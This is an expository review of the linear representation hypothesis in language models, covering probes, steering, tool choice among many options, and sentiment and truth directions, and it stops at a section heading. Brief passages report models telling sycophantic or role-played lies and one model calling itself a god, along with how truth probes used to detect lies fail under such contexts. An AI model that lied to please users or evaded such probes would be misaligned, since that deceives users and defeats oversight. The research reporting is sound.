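# The linear representation hypothesis for choices among many options in language models

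## What it means for a choice to be a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their internal activations. Much of interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, assumes some version of it. The phrase has become common only recently. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found two new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

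The best-known evidence concerns features with two values, such as whether a film review is positive or negative, or whether a statement is true or false. A direction suits these features well because a line has two ends. But language models also choose among many options. An assistant with fifteen software tools, such as a calendar, a calculator and a weather service, has to choose one to call, and there is no obvious way to arrange fifteen alternatives along a single line.

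### Hidden states, logits and methods

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then updates the lists layer by layer, using information from earlier tokens. A token's list after a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. A model with seven or eight billion parameters typically has hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Each hidden state is therefore a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space.

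After the last layer, the model scores each possible next token by multiplying the hidden state $h$ by the unembedding matrix, which has one row $u$ for every token in the vocabulary. The product $u \cdot h$ is that token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For two tokens A and B, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is $(u_A - u_B) \cdot h$, so this last step compares the two tokens along a single direction. Researchers can build such an output direction from the names of any two options. But moving a hidden state along it may only raise the score of a name, without changing whatever led the model to prefer the option.

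To find directions in earlier layers, researchers usually start with a linear probe. They collect hidden states, label each one, and fit a classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the coordinates, without changing the model. An alternative that takes less computation is the difference of means, which is the average hidden state of one class minus the average of the other.

Researchers also intervene on the model, since neither method changes what it does. In steering, they add a vector to a hidden state and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they copy a hidden state from one run into another. Suppose a model is asked about tomorrow's weather in one run and asked to book a meeting in the other. If copying a hidden state from the weather run into the meeting run makes the model call the weather service, the copied state carried the choice, or at least enough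 information for later layers to make it.

### Strong, weak and testable forms

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the hypothesis the form that most later work cites. They split it into two properties. Decomposability means that one can describe a hidden state in terms of features that make sense independently of each other. Linearity means that each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$, and that a hidden state in which several features are active is their weighted sum:

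$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

Here $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The strengths can depend on the text in nonlinear ways, but the last step, from strengths to hidden state, has to be linear.

Elhage and colleagues expect networks to store features linearly mainly because linear features are easy to use. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of weighted sums, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature with one weighted sum. A feature stored along a curve would take more than one step to recover. They present this as an intuition about efficiency, not a proof. They also argue that a network can hold more features than it has dimensions, because high-dimensional spaces have room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. This arrangement, which they call superposition, causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight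 activity in others. They caution that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how much of a network fits this picture. The strong form is that all the features a network uses are linear directions, and the weak form is that some are. Smith thought there was considerable evidence for the weak form but that the strong form was probably false. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that "is wrong" would have been better in the title than "could be wrong".

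Lee and colleagues argue that neither the strong nor the weak form is usable as a working hypothesis. They list several counterexamples to the strong form, any one of which is enough to refute it. The weak form can't be refuted because it covers only "some" features, so a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of them. Results also depend on the test data. GloVe, an early system for turning words into vectors, scored 75% on one set of word analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") and under 30% on a larger one.

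Their remedy is to fix four things before asking anything: the model, the location of the hidden state, the feature, and the data over which to evaluate it. They then separate two claims. The first concerns the formation of a representation. Let $h(x)$ be the hidden state at the chosen location for input $x$, and $y(x)$ the correct value of the feature. The model represents the feature linearly there if some weights $W$ and offsets $b$ satisfy

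$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\ell\left(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $D$ is the data, $\ell$ measures the error of a prediction, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance set for the test. The other claim concerns use. Take a representation that passes this test and specify an intervention on the hidden state. The model causally uses the representation if the intervention changes the output in the corresponding way.

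A hidden state can contain information that no later layer uses. A probe will still recover that information, so finding it with a probe does not show that the model uses it.

### From two options to K

For a feature with $K$ mutually exclusive options, the probe computes one score per option, $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, and predicts the option with the highest score. The definition above still applies, with the share of wrong predictions as the error.

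The ranking of the options depends only on the differences $w_j - w_k$ between score vectors, because adding the same vector $c$ to every $w_k$ shifts every score by the same amount, $c \cdot h$. There are $K(K-1)/2$ of these differences, one per pair of options. If we take the last option as a reference, every difference that doesn't involve it is one of the $K-1$ differences $w_1 - w_K, \dots, w_{K-1} - w_K$ minus another. The differences therefore span at most $K-1$ dimensions, which for $K = 2$ leaves the familiar single direction.

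| | Two options | Fifteen options |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered pairs | 1 | 105 |
| Most dimensions the score differences can span | 1 | 14 |
| Accuracy of a uniform random guess | 50% | 6.7% |

The bottom row changes how to judge a probe's accuracy. An accuracy of 60% is only ten percentage points above chance for a binary feature, but it is nine times the chance rate for a choice among fifteen options. These chance rates assume that the options are equally common. If the model calls one particular tool in 40% of cases, a probe that always predicts that tool is 40% accurate, so the baseline should be 40% instead of the chance rate.

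A choice among fifteen options needs at most fourteen dimensions, and it can need far fewer. For example, a model could store its choice as a single number $t$, with $t = k$ for option $k$. A linear probe can then give option $k$ the score $kt - k^2/2$, which equals $t^2/2$ minus half the squared distance between $t$ and $k$. Since $t^2/2$ is the same for all options, the option nearest to $t$ always scores highest. The probe therefore separates all fifteen options perfectly along one line.

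### Four claims about fifteen options

That example shows why "represented linearly" is ambiguous for a choice among many options. It can mean that the options are linearly decodable, that each has its own direction, that these directions are evenly spread, or that the model causally uses them.

Linear decodability, the weakest condition, requires only that a probe recover the option on new examples. The fifteen points on a line satisfy it.

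Fifteen points on a line do not give each option its own direction, meaning a vector along which movement favours that option over every other. Option 7 has no such vector, because moving up the line leads to 8 and moving down leads to 6. If the points were evenly spaced on a circle, each option would have one, pointing outward from the centre. But neighbouring vectors would be only 24 degrees apart and all fifteen would lie in the same two dimensions, so a push towards one option would also strongly favour its neighbours over the options on the far side.

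Even when each option has a direction, that direction may not be the only one. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, studied short biographies of people in 28 professions, encoded by the language model BERT. They estimated the subspace that encodes profession with a linear classifier and with LEACE, a method designed to erase a concept. A probe could predict profession from either subspace about as well as from the full hidden state. But much of the information about profession remained outside the classifier's subspace, while almost none remained outside LEACE's. The same was true of gender, a binary concept for which each subspace is a single direction. BERT stores the information redundantly, and the direction a researcher reports depends partly on the estimation method.

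The means of $K$ options form a simplex if none of them lies in the flat space through the others. Two options form a segment, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron, while fifteen form a simplex that spans fourteen dimensions. The options are evenly spread when the simplex is regular, meaning that every pair of corners is equally far apart. The vectors from the centre of a regular simplex to its corners, scaled to length 1, sum to zero. Squaring that sum gives $K + K(K-1)c = 0$, where $c$ is the cosine between any two of the vectors, so $c = -1/(K-1)$. Two options therefore point in opposite directions. Fifteen options have pairwise cosines of about −0.07, an angle of 94 degrees, which is hard to distinguish from the near-perpendicular angles between random vectors in a high-dimensional space.

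Angles also depend on the coordinates used to measure them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that stretching or shearing the space changes cosines but not linear decodability. A suitable stretch turns any simplex into a regular one. Anyone who reports that options are evenly spread therefore has to state which measure of angle they used and why it is the right one for the model.

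This geometry does not establish that the model uses the directions. Researchers have to intervene on the model to test that, and the test is harder to pass with fifteen options than with two, because a model steered away from one of two options can only choose the other. A steering vector that moves the model away from the calendar could lead it to choose any of the fourteen other tools, so the relevant measure is how often the model switches to the intended one. Fifteen tools give 210 ordered switches to test.

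Swapping only part of a hidden state gives a more precise test. Lee and colleagues describe a method that learns a rotation of the space, then replaces the component in a chosen subspace with the same component from a different run. If the fourteen dimensions that separate the tools determine the choice, replacing only those with values from a run where the model chose another tool should make it choose that tool instead.

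### Reading and writing directions

The "direction" of a feature can refer to either of two vectors, though researchers often use the term as if there were only one. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes a feature's representation vector, which the model adds to the hidden state when the feature is present, from its probe vector, which recovers the feature's strength.

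They illustrate the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose, for convenience, that the model writes "cat" as $(1, 0)$ and "happy" as $(1, 1)$. These vectors are 45 degrees apart, so reading "cat" along its own writing direction would wrongly give a score of 1 to a happy text with no cat in it. The correct reading vector for "cat" is $(1, -1)$, which gives 1 on the "cat" vector and 0 on the "happy" vector. For "happy" it is $(0, 1)$. A reading vector must be perpendicular to the vectors the model writes for *other* features.

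Steering by adding the writing direction $(1, 0)$ raises the "cat" reading by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged. Adding the reading vector $(1, -1)$ raises "cat" by 2 but also lowers "happy" by 1. A probe's weights can thus be accurate for detection and still have side effects when used for steering. The difference in mean activations between texts with and without cats, if the texts are otherwise alike, would recover the writing direction.

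Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's reading and writing vectors can be almost perpendicular while every feature remains recoverable. This requires long vectors. If all vectors have length close to 1 and recovery is nearly exact, each feature's two vectors must almost coincide. Garg and colleagues also show that linear reading can require more dimensions. Suppose a model stores $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. With an arbitrary decoder, a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough. If the decoder has to be linear, the required number grows nearly with the square of $k$. So the formula of Elhage and colleagues, a weighted sum of feature directions, does not by itself guarantee that a linear probe can read every feature.

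The same list of numbers can also play different roles within one experiment. Arditi and others studied refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. They computed a difference of means and added it to hidden states, so its length affected the result. They also removed the hidden states' component along it, which depends only on the line it lies on. Both interventions worked, but Yao and colleagues take the first to support a claim about a displacement and the second to support a claim about a line.

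### What a probe can fit without any structure

Hidden states have so many coordinates that a linear probe can fit meaningless labels. For example, 100 prompts for each of fifteen tools give 1,500 hidden states, each with 4,096 coordinates. Fitting the scores for one tool means solving 1,500 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns, and an exact solution exists for every labelling unless the hidden states are linearly dependent. The probe can therefore reach 100% accuracy on the examples used to fit it even if the tool names are shuffled at random.

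Testing on new prompts removes most of this illusion. With shuffled labels, accuracy there should fall to about 6.7%. It may not fall that far if the new prompts share wording with the old ones, because the probe can then memorise which phrase goes with which label. Researchers can measure this memorisation with control labels. They assign each recurring phrase or template an arbitrary label, keep it the same in the fitting and test data, and fit the same kind of probe. Any accuracy this probe reaches comes from memorising. Lee and colleagues trace the idea to the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang (2019), who used the term selectivity for how much better a probe performs on the real task than on the control.

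It also matters what is new in the test data. Naowarat and colleagues used separate data to estimate a concept's subspace, train the probe and test it. They did this on HuBERT, a model of speech, for 39 speech sounds and for the identity of the speaker. The sounds were the same in all three sets, and the best methods found subspaces that worked well on the new data. The speakers were not the same in all three sets, and a subspace estimated from 40 speakers did poorly at telling 40 others apart, though it worked almost perfectly when estimated on the speakers used for the probe. Estimating from 1,172 speakers while keeping 40 dimensions helped only a little. Similarly, a probe for tool choice could work on new requests for the fifteen tools it was fitted on but fail on a sixteenth.

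### Properties of the input and decisions of the model

Most work on the hypothesis concerns features of the input. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the text alone, independent of any language model. For example, whether a request is about the weather is a feature. Whether a particular model will answer it by calling the weather service also depends on the model, so it is not a feature in this sense.

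Lee and colleagues' definition covers both, since the label $y(x)$ can be the right tool for the request or the tool the model calls. But the two are easy to confuse in an experiment. If a model picks the right tool 95% of the time, a probe that perfectly detects the right tool will also predict the model's choice 95% of the time, even if it detects only the topic of the request. The two labels differ only in the remaining 5% of cases, where the model errs, so those are the cases that can show which label the probe predicts.

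The significance of a successful probe also depends on its token position and layer. Once the model has written a tool's name, a probe at a later position may just pick up that name. At the position just before the name, a linear probe is almost guaranteed to recover the choice after the last layer. If the fifteen names begin with different tokens and the model always takes the highest-scoring one, the unembedding rows for those tokens already form a perfect linear probe for the choice. Finding a choice along directions is therefore a substantive result only in earlier layers.

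A model may have no internal representation of its choice. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, argues that a system can know something without storing it explicitly. A chess program may move its knights correctly because many small heuristics together produce legal moves, with no internal variable for the rule. A language model could choose tools the same way. One component could add to the calendar's logit when a date appears, and another could add to the calculator's logit when there are digits. Probes in the middle layers would then recover dates and digits, while the choice itself would exist only at the output.

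## Evidence for two binary features, sentiment and truth

Experiments from 2023 gave good evidence that models store the sentiment of a text and the truth of a statement as something like internal variables, each along a single direction, and that later layers use them. Work since then has narrowed this claim, especially for truth.

### Sentiment in film reviews

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a template to write film reviews that were either positive (for example, the reviewer found the film incredible and enjoyed it) or negative (the reviewer found it horrible and hated it). The model had to complete a verdict on the film.

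They took the hidden states at the adjective and looked for a sentiment direction in five ways. The first two were the difference of means and a linear probe fitted by logistic regression. The next two don't use the labels. K-means sorts the hidden states into two clusters and takes the vector between their centres, and principal component analysis takes the direction along which the hidden states vary most. The fifth, distributed alignment search, looks for the direction that most changes the model's output when the component along it is replaced with the one from a review of the opposite sentiment.

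In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between the directions found by the five methods ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. None of the directions had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues concluded that all five methods were finding noisy versions of one direction.

To test whether the model used it, for each direction they swapped only the component along that direction between positive and negative reviews, and counted how often the model's verdict switched. They did this in Pythia-1.4b, first on template reviews with new adjectives, then on real one-sentence reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The directions came from the template reviews in both cases, and the figures are for the best layer.

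| Method | Verdicts switched, template reviews | Verdicts switched, real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal component analysis | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

All five methods easily beat the random direction, but most of their effect disappeared on real reviews. Distributed alignment search kept the most. It is also the only method that optimises the model's output directly, so the direction it finds could work by pushing hidden states into regions they never normally reach, a risk Tigges and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a second dimension lowered its rate on real reviews to 49%, and adding a third lowered it to 39%. This looks more like overfitting to the template than like a sentiment feature that needs extra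 dimensions.

Their strongest evidence came from an ablation, which removes part of a hidden state to measure how accuracy changes. They selected real reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. When they removed the component along the sentiment direction from every token at every layer, accuracy fell to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

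Removing the component only at the commas still lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the full effect. Since a comma has no sentiment of its own, the model had apparently gathered the sentiment of the preceding words there for later layers to use.

Tigges and colleagues examined this more closely with stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and the model has to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. Patching the whole phrase about a person's taste, including its comma, reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 75%. Patching only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and patching only the commas by 37%. In another version, they ended each phrase with a full stop and inserted irrelevant text after it. With 22 tokens of such text, the full stops mattered slightly more than the phrases. A researcher looking for a model's choice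 of tool might likewise find it at a punctuation mark after the request rather than at the words that name the task.

Lee and colleagues note that probing and steering results for sentiment peak in the middle layers and decline towards the end. If the sentiment direction only raised the scores of words such as "great", we would expect it to work best near the output.

Tigges and colleagues also considered whether they had found one direction with two ends or the difference between a "positive" direction and a "negative" one. They concluded that the question has no definite answer. If $v$ marks any emotionally charged word and $s$ is the sentiment direction, then $v + s$ can serve as a positive direction and $v - s$ as a negative one, and these span the same plane as $v$ and $s$.

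*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) repeated the steering test with more comparisons. At strengths between 1% and 5% of the hidden state's length, a sentiment direction fitted with labels shifted the model's preference between positive and negative more than emotion directions or 50 random directions did. The paper concludes only that the output is sensitive to these directions, which does not show that the model normally relies on them. Ablation comes closer to showing reliance because it removes a component that the model itself produced.

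### True and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They assembled collections of simple statements, each with its own topic and template. One collection covers which countries cities are in, another covers the English meanings of Spanish words, and two compare numbers. They added versions with "not", versions that join two statements with "and" or "or", and three less tidy collections from earlier work.

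A direction that separates true from false statements might instead separate likely from unlikely text. For the plain statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. For negated statements about cities, the correlation was −0.63. For example, the model assigned "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also built a collection of 10,000 texts that make no factual claims and end in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely.

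Marks and Tegmark located the relevant hidden states by patching. Their prompt contained two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the false claim that Chicago is in Canada. They then copied in hidden states from a run about Toronto, for which the claim is true. The states that shifted the model's output towards TRUE were at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including its full stop), and just before the answer. The second of these is the kind of position where sentiment information had collected in Pythia.

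At those positions they fitted several kinds of probe, including the difference of means, which they call a mass-mean probe. They preferred it to logistic regression because it can recover the writing direction even when the statements also vary along a second feature that is not perpendicular to truth. In that case, logistic regression tilts its weights to avoid interference from the second feature, which gives a good reading vector but not the writing direction, as with "cat" and "happy".

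The probes transferred between topics with little in common. In the two larger models, probes fitted on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy, regardless of the fitting method. Probes fitted on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where the more probable statements were not generally the true ones.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later checked whether wording alone could explain such transfer. A classifier given only the words and trained on plain and negated statements about cities scored 0.50 on negated translations, which is chance. The published difference-of-means probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the same transfer.

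Marks and Tegmark then tried to make the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. They took a truth direction from one collection and scaled it so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. They added it to the hidden states of false Spanish translations and subtracted it from those of true ones. On their measure, 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or true statements FALSE as confidently as it normally labels false ones.

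| Direction fitted on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means had about twice the effect of logistic regression, although the two methods classified the translations about equally well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found a similar result in newer LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models, where the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was.

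The last row of the table complicates the claim about truth, because a direction that classified true and false statements unreliably still moved the models most of the way from FALSE to TRUE. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the plain Spanish translations. Making a statement seem more plausible could therefore be enough to change its label, so a large effect doesn't show which feature the intervention changed. Their statements were also all uncontroversial, so the experiment cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

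In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest one possible reason why a model trained only to predict text would keep track of truth. True statements tend to occur together, as do false ones, so whether the earlier statements in a text are true helps predict what comes next. They trained a one-layer model on artificial data with this property. It first memorised individual facts and only later began to separate true from false along a linear subspace, which improved its predictions.

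### How negation adds a second dimension

Marks and Tegmark had noticed that the direction separating true from false statements about cities did not always match the direction for the negated statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model the two were opposite in early layers, perpendicular somewhat later, and aligned only after that. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a simple formula that explains the mismatch:

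$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean hidden state for the collection the statement comes from. The truth label $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a polarity-sensitive one that points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

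The product $\tau p$ is +1 whenever the statement, with any "not" removed, would be true. "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so the product is +1, as it is for "Paris is in France". In this example, $t_P$ tracks whether Paris and France belong together, much like the "close association" feature that Marks and Tegmark had proposed.

Now fit a probe on affirmative statements alone. With $p = 1$, true statements average $\mu + t_G + t_P$ and false ones average $\mu - t_G - t_P$. The difference of means is $2(t_G + t_P)$, so the probe reads along $w = t_G + t_P$. A negated statement lies at $\tau(t_G - t_P)$ from its own mean, and its score relative to that mean is

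$$w \cdot (h - \mu) = \tau\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \tau\left(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\right).$$

The cross terms cancel, so the angle between the two vectors makes no difference. If $t_P$ is shorter than $t_G$, the probe still ranks true negated statements above false ones. If the two have equal length, true and false negated statements get the same score and the probe is useless. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe ranks them backwards. Take $t_G = (1, 0)$ and a perpendicular $t_P$ of length 1 or 1.5:

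| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | Score if $t_P = (0, 1)$ | Score if $t_P = (0, 1.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | 2 | 3.25 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | +1 | −2 | −3.25 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1.25 |

Fitting the probe on equal numbers of both kinds of statement, after subtracting each kind's mean, solves this problem. The $t_P$ terms then cancel, and the difference of means becomes $2t_G$.

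One dimension is therefore still enough to read whether a statement is true, but changing its representation from false to true takes two. The change requires adding $2(t_G + t_P)$ if the statement is affirmative and $2(t_G - t_P)$ if it is negated. No single vector works for both, so even a binary label may need two dimensions.

Bürger and colleagues tested the formula mainly on layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. They estimated both directions from all topics but one and tested them on the remaining topic. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. Along $t_G$, AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while along $t_P$ it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in five other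 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

The formula alone does not show that a general truth direction exists. It fits equally well with one truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones, because $t_G + t_P$ and $t_G - t_P$ span the same plane as $t_G$ and $t_P$. Results on other kinds of statement favour $t_G$. It also separated true from false in German translations and in statements joined by "and" or "or", none of which Bürger and colleagues had used to estimate it. True and false number comparisons separated along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$, as if the model represented them as neither affirmative nor negated.

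However, after Bürger and colleagues removed the plane from the hidden states, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, using features that did not carry over to other topics. They also did not intervene on the plane, so their results show what a probe can read from the model but not how the model uses that information.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%, which makes $t_P$ roughly twice as long in the formula. Probes fitted on affirmative statements should then rank negated ones backwards, and they did between layers 4 and 10, with an AUROC near 0. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had chosen, each direction accounted for about 33%. In the middle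 layers, $t_G$ accounted for the larger share and the probes transferred well to negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing.

The second dimension may also fade as models improve. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the direction for affirmative statements and the general direction are more closely aligned in more capable models. Marks and Tegmark (2023) had found preliminary evidence of this. In their 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, but in the 70-billion-parameter model both types separated along a common direction.

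### Changes of domain

Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require counting, which are harder than those about city names and Spanish vocabulary. One example is a claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe fitted on lists of two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe fitted on lists of five reached 0.82. Probes fitted on one-operation equations transferred well to simple facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96, but did worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three.

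Probes fitted on one question-answering dataset can fail almost completely on others. According to *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes fitted on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, where 0.5 is chance. Fitting on more than one dataset raised the scores of several instruction-tuned models by more than 20 points but barely helped the older GPT-2 models.

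Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) drew the most sceptical conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, taking their results as evidence against any universal geometry of truth. They studied a different label, whether the model's own answer is correct, in three models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on one factual-recall dataset also worked on others, but probes for more distant tasks had nearly perpendicular directions. The less similar two probes were, the worse they did on each other's task.

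However, perpendicular probes do not rule out a single direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements. In the example with $t_P = (0, 1)$, the probe for affirmative statements points along $(1, 1)$ and the probe for negated ones along $(1, -1)$. These probes are perpendicular, and neither can tell true from false on the other's statements, but the direction $(1, 0)$ does so perfectly for both kinds.

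Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, looked for such a shared direction in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes fitted on any one of five types of truth also worked on the other four, but on only some honesty benchmarks. A probe fitted on all the domains together did well on each one, so Ying and colleagues infer that there are directions common to all of them.

The joint probe's success is weaker evidence for a shared truth direction than it may seem. Suppose that truth moves the hidden state along a vector $a$ in one domain and along a perpendicular vector $b$ in another. A probe along $a + b$ still detects both, since $(a + b) \cdot a = \|a\|^2$ and $(a + b) \cdot b = \|b\|^2$. Distinguishing a shared direction from a sum of separate ones requires testing on a domain that was not used to fit the probe. The transfer tests among the five types of truth do this,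 as do Bürger and colleagues' tests on left-out topics.

### Changes of conversation

What a direction represents can also reverse within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each with an answer. They trained a probe to predict whether the answer was factual from the model's hidden state at "Yes" or "No". When the user announced an "opposite day" on which every answer should be wrong, the probe's predictions reversed.

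Lampinen and colleagues refitted the probe with examples from opposite day included, because the original probe might have learnt only which answer was appropriate, and on opposite day that is the wrong answer. They then replayed two longer conversations to the model, one about whether it was conscious and another in which it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic.

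The model's answers also changed after that conversation. Its accuracy fell from 78% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two models about machine consciousness, the readings switched back and forth with the side Gemma was playing. Fictional stories on similar themes had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role, and do not take the reversals to show a change in its beliefs. They tested few conversations, and the smallest model they tried, with 4 billion parameters, changed little. But in their steering experiments, the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, which is a practical problem.

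Bürger and colleagues' formula helps explain such reversals. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) likens the role a context assigns to the model to the polarity of a statement. In the formula, $p$ is replaced by a variable that is +1 when the context calls for true answers and −1 when it calls for false ones. A probe fitted only in honest contexts then picks up the sum of two directions, one for truth and one for the answer the context calls for. Its accuracy can fall below chance in a deceptive context even if the model still represents the truth. The paper recommends fitting on both kinds of context where labelled examples exist, and applying one fixed direction to every condition before concluding that the representation has changed. Lampinen and colleagues had included one kind of reversal in their fitting data, but this did not protect the probe against another kind.

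Smaller changes of format also affect truth probes. Poulis and colleagues found that asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting the statement, made the probe directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original ones. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes fitted on single statements generalize quite well to short conversations that end in a lie, but very poorly to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier. Bürger and colleagues detected lies in role-played scenarios with 94% accuracy, but they read the hidden state at the last token of the lying reply, so their result is little evidence about detecting lies that come earlier in a conversation.

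### Changes of model

A direction from one model generally means nothing in another, because each model develops its own coordinates during training. Bürger and colleagues found the same pattern in six models, but they estimated the directions separately in each. Translating a direction from one model to another is a stronger test. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) tried this with Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, scoring whether the models' text was faithful to its context. Scores from one model's probe had a correlation of 0.10 with the other model's own scores. Rotating one model's space to match the other's raised the correlation to 0.31, still below the level among models descended from the same parent.

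Further training can also rearrange a model's directions. Ying and colleagues found that in base models, compared with the chat models made from them, probes transferred substantially better between ordinary truth and sycophantic lying, which means saying something false to agree with the user. Chat training had moved the two further apart. A direction found in a base model therefore needs to be tested again after chat training.

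### The standard for a choice among many options

A linear account of how a model chooses among fifteen tools should pass at least the tests that researchers applied to sentiment and truth: the directions it proposes should predict the choice on held-out examples, transfer to new settings, and have a specific causal effect on the choice.

A probe has to do better on held-out requests than a classifier that sees only the words in them. This is hard because requests for a weather service nearly always mention the weather.

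For transfer, the new requests should differ in ways that might mix or reverse the directions, as negation did for truth. A user might ask the assistant *not* to use the calendar, write in another language, or make the request late in a long conversation. With fifteen options there is more room for such mixing. Suppose that each tool $k$ contributes a vector $a_k$ that is the same for all requests and a vector $b_k$ whose sign depends on the wording:

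$$h \approx \mu + a_k + p\, b_k$$

The differences among the $a_k$ span at most 14 dimensions, and so do those among the $b_k$. The choice could therefore occupy up to 28 dimensions, just as truth occupied two when one might have been enough. A probe fitted on one kind of wording would recover only the sums $a_k + b_k$, and could fail on the other kind for the same reason that probes fitted on affirmative statements fail on negated ones.

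The causal test should use directions estimated from one set of requests to change the model's choice on another. The model should switch to the intended tool about as reliably as it chooses that tool when a request calls for it, and random vectors of the same length should have little effect. Given Marks and Tegmark's experiment with likely text, researchers should also test directions fitted to rival explanations, such as the topic of the request or the name of the tool, and these should be clearly less effective at switching the model to the intended tool. If a direction for "mentions a date" makes the model open the calendar as often as the supposed calendar direction does, the experiment has not shown that the model represents its choice.

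## Why the output layer might keep options apart

A linear probe can tell apart fifteen options arranged on a line, a circle or a simplex, so it isn't obvious which shape to look for in a model that chooses among fifteen tools. The model's last step, which turns a hidden state into token scores, gives some reason to expect the options to spread out. This reason is strong at the last layer but much weaker in earlier layers.

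### Flat boundaries between options

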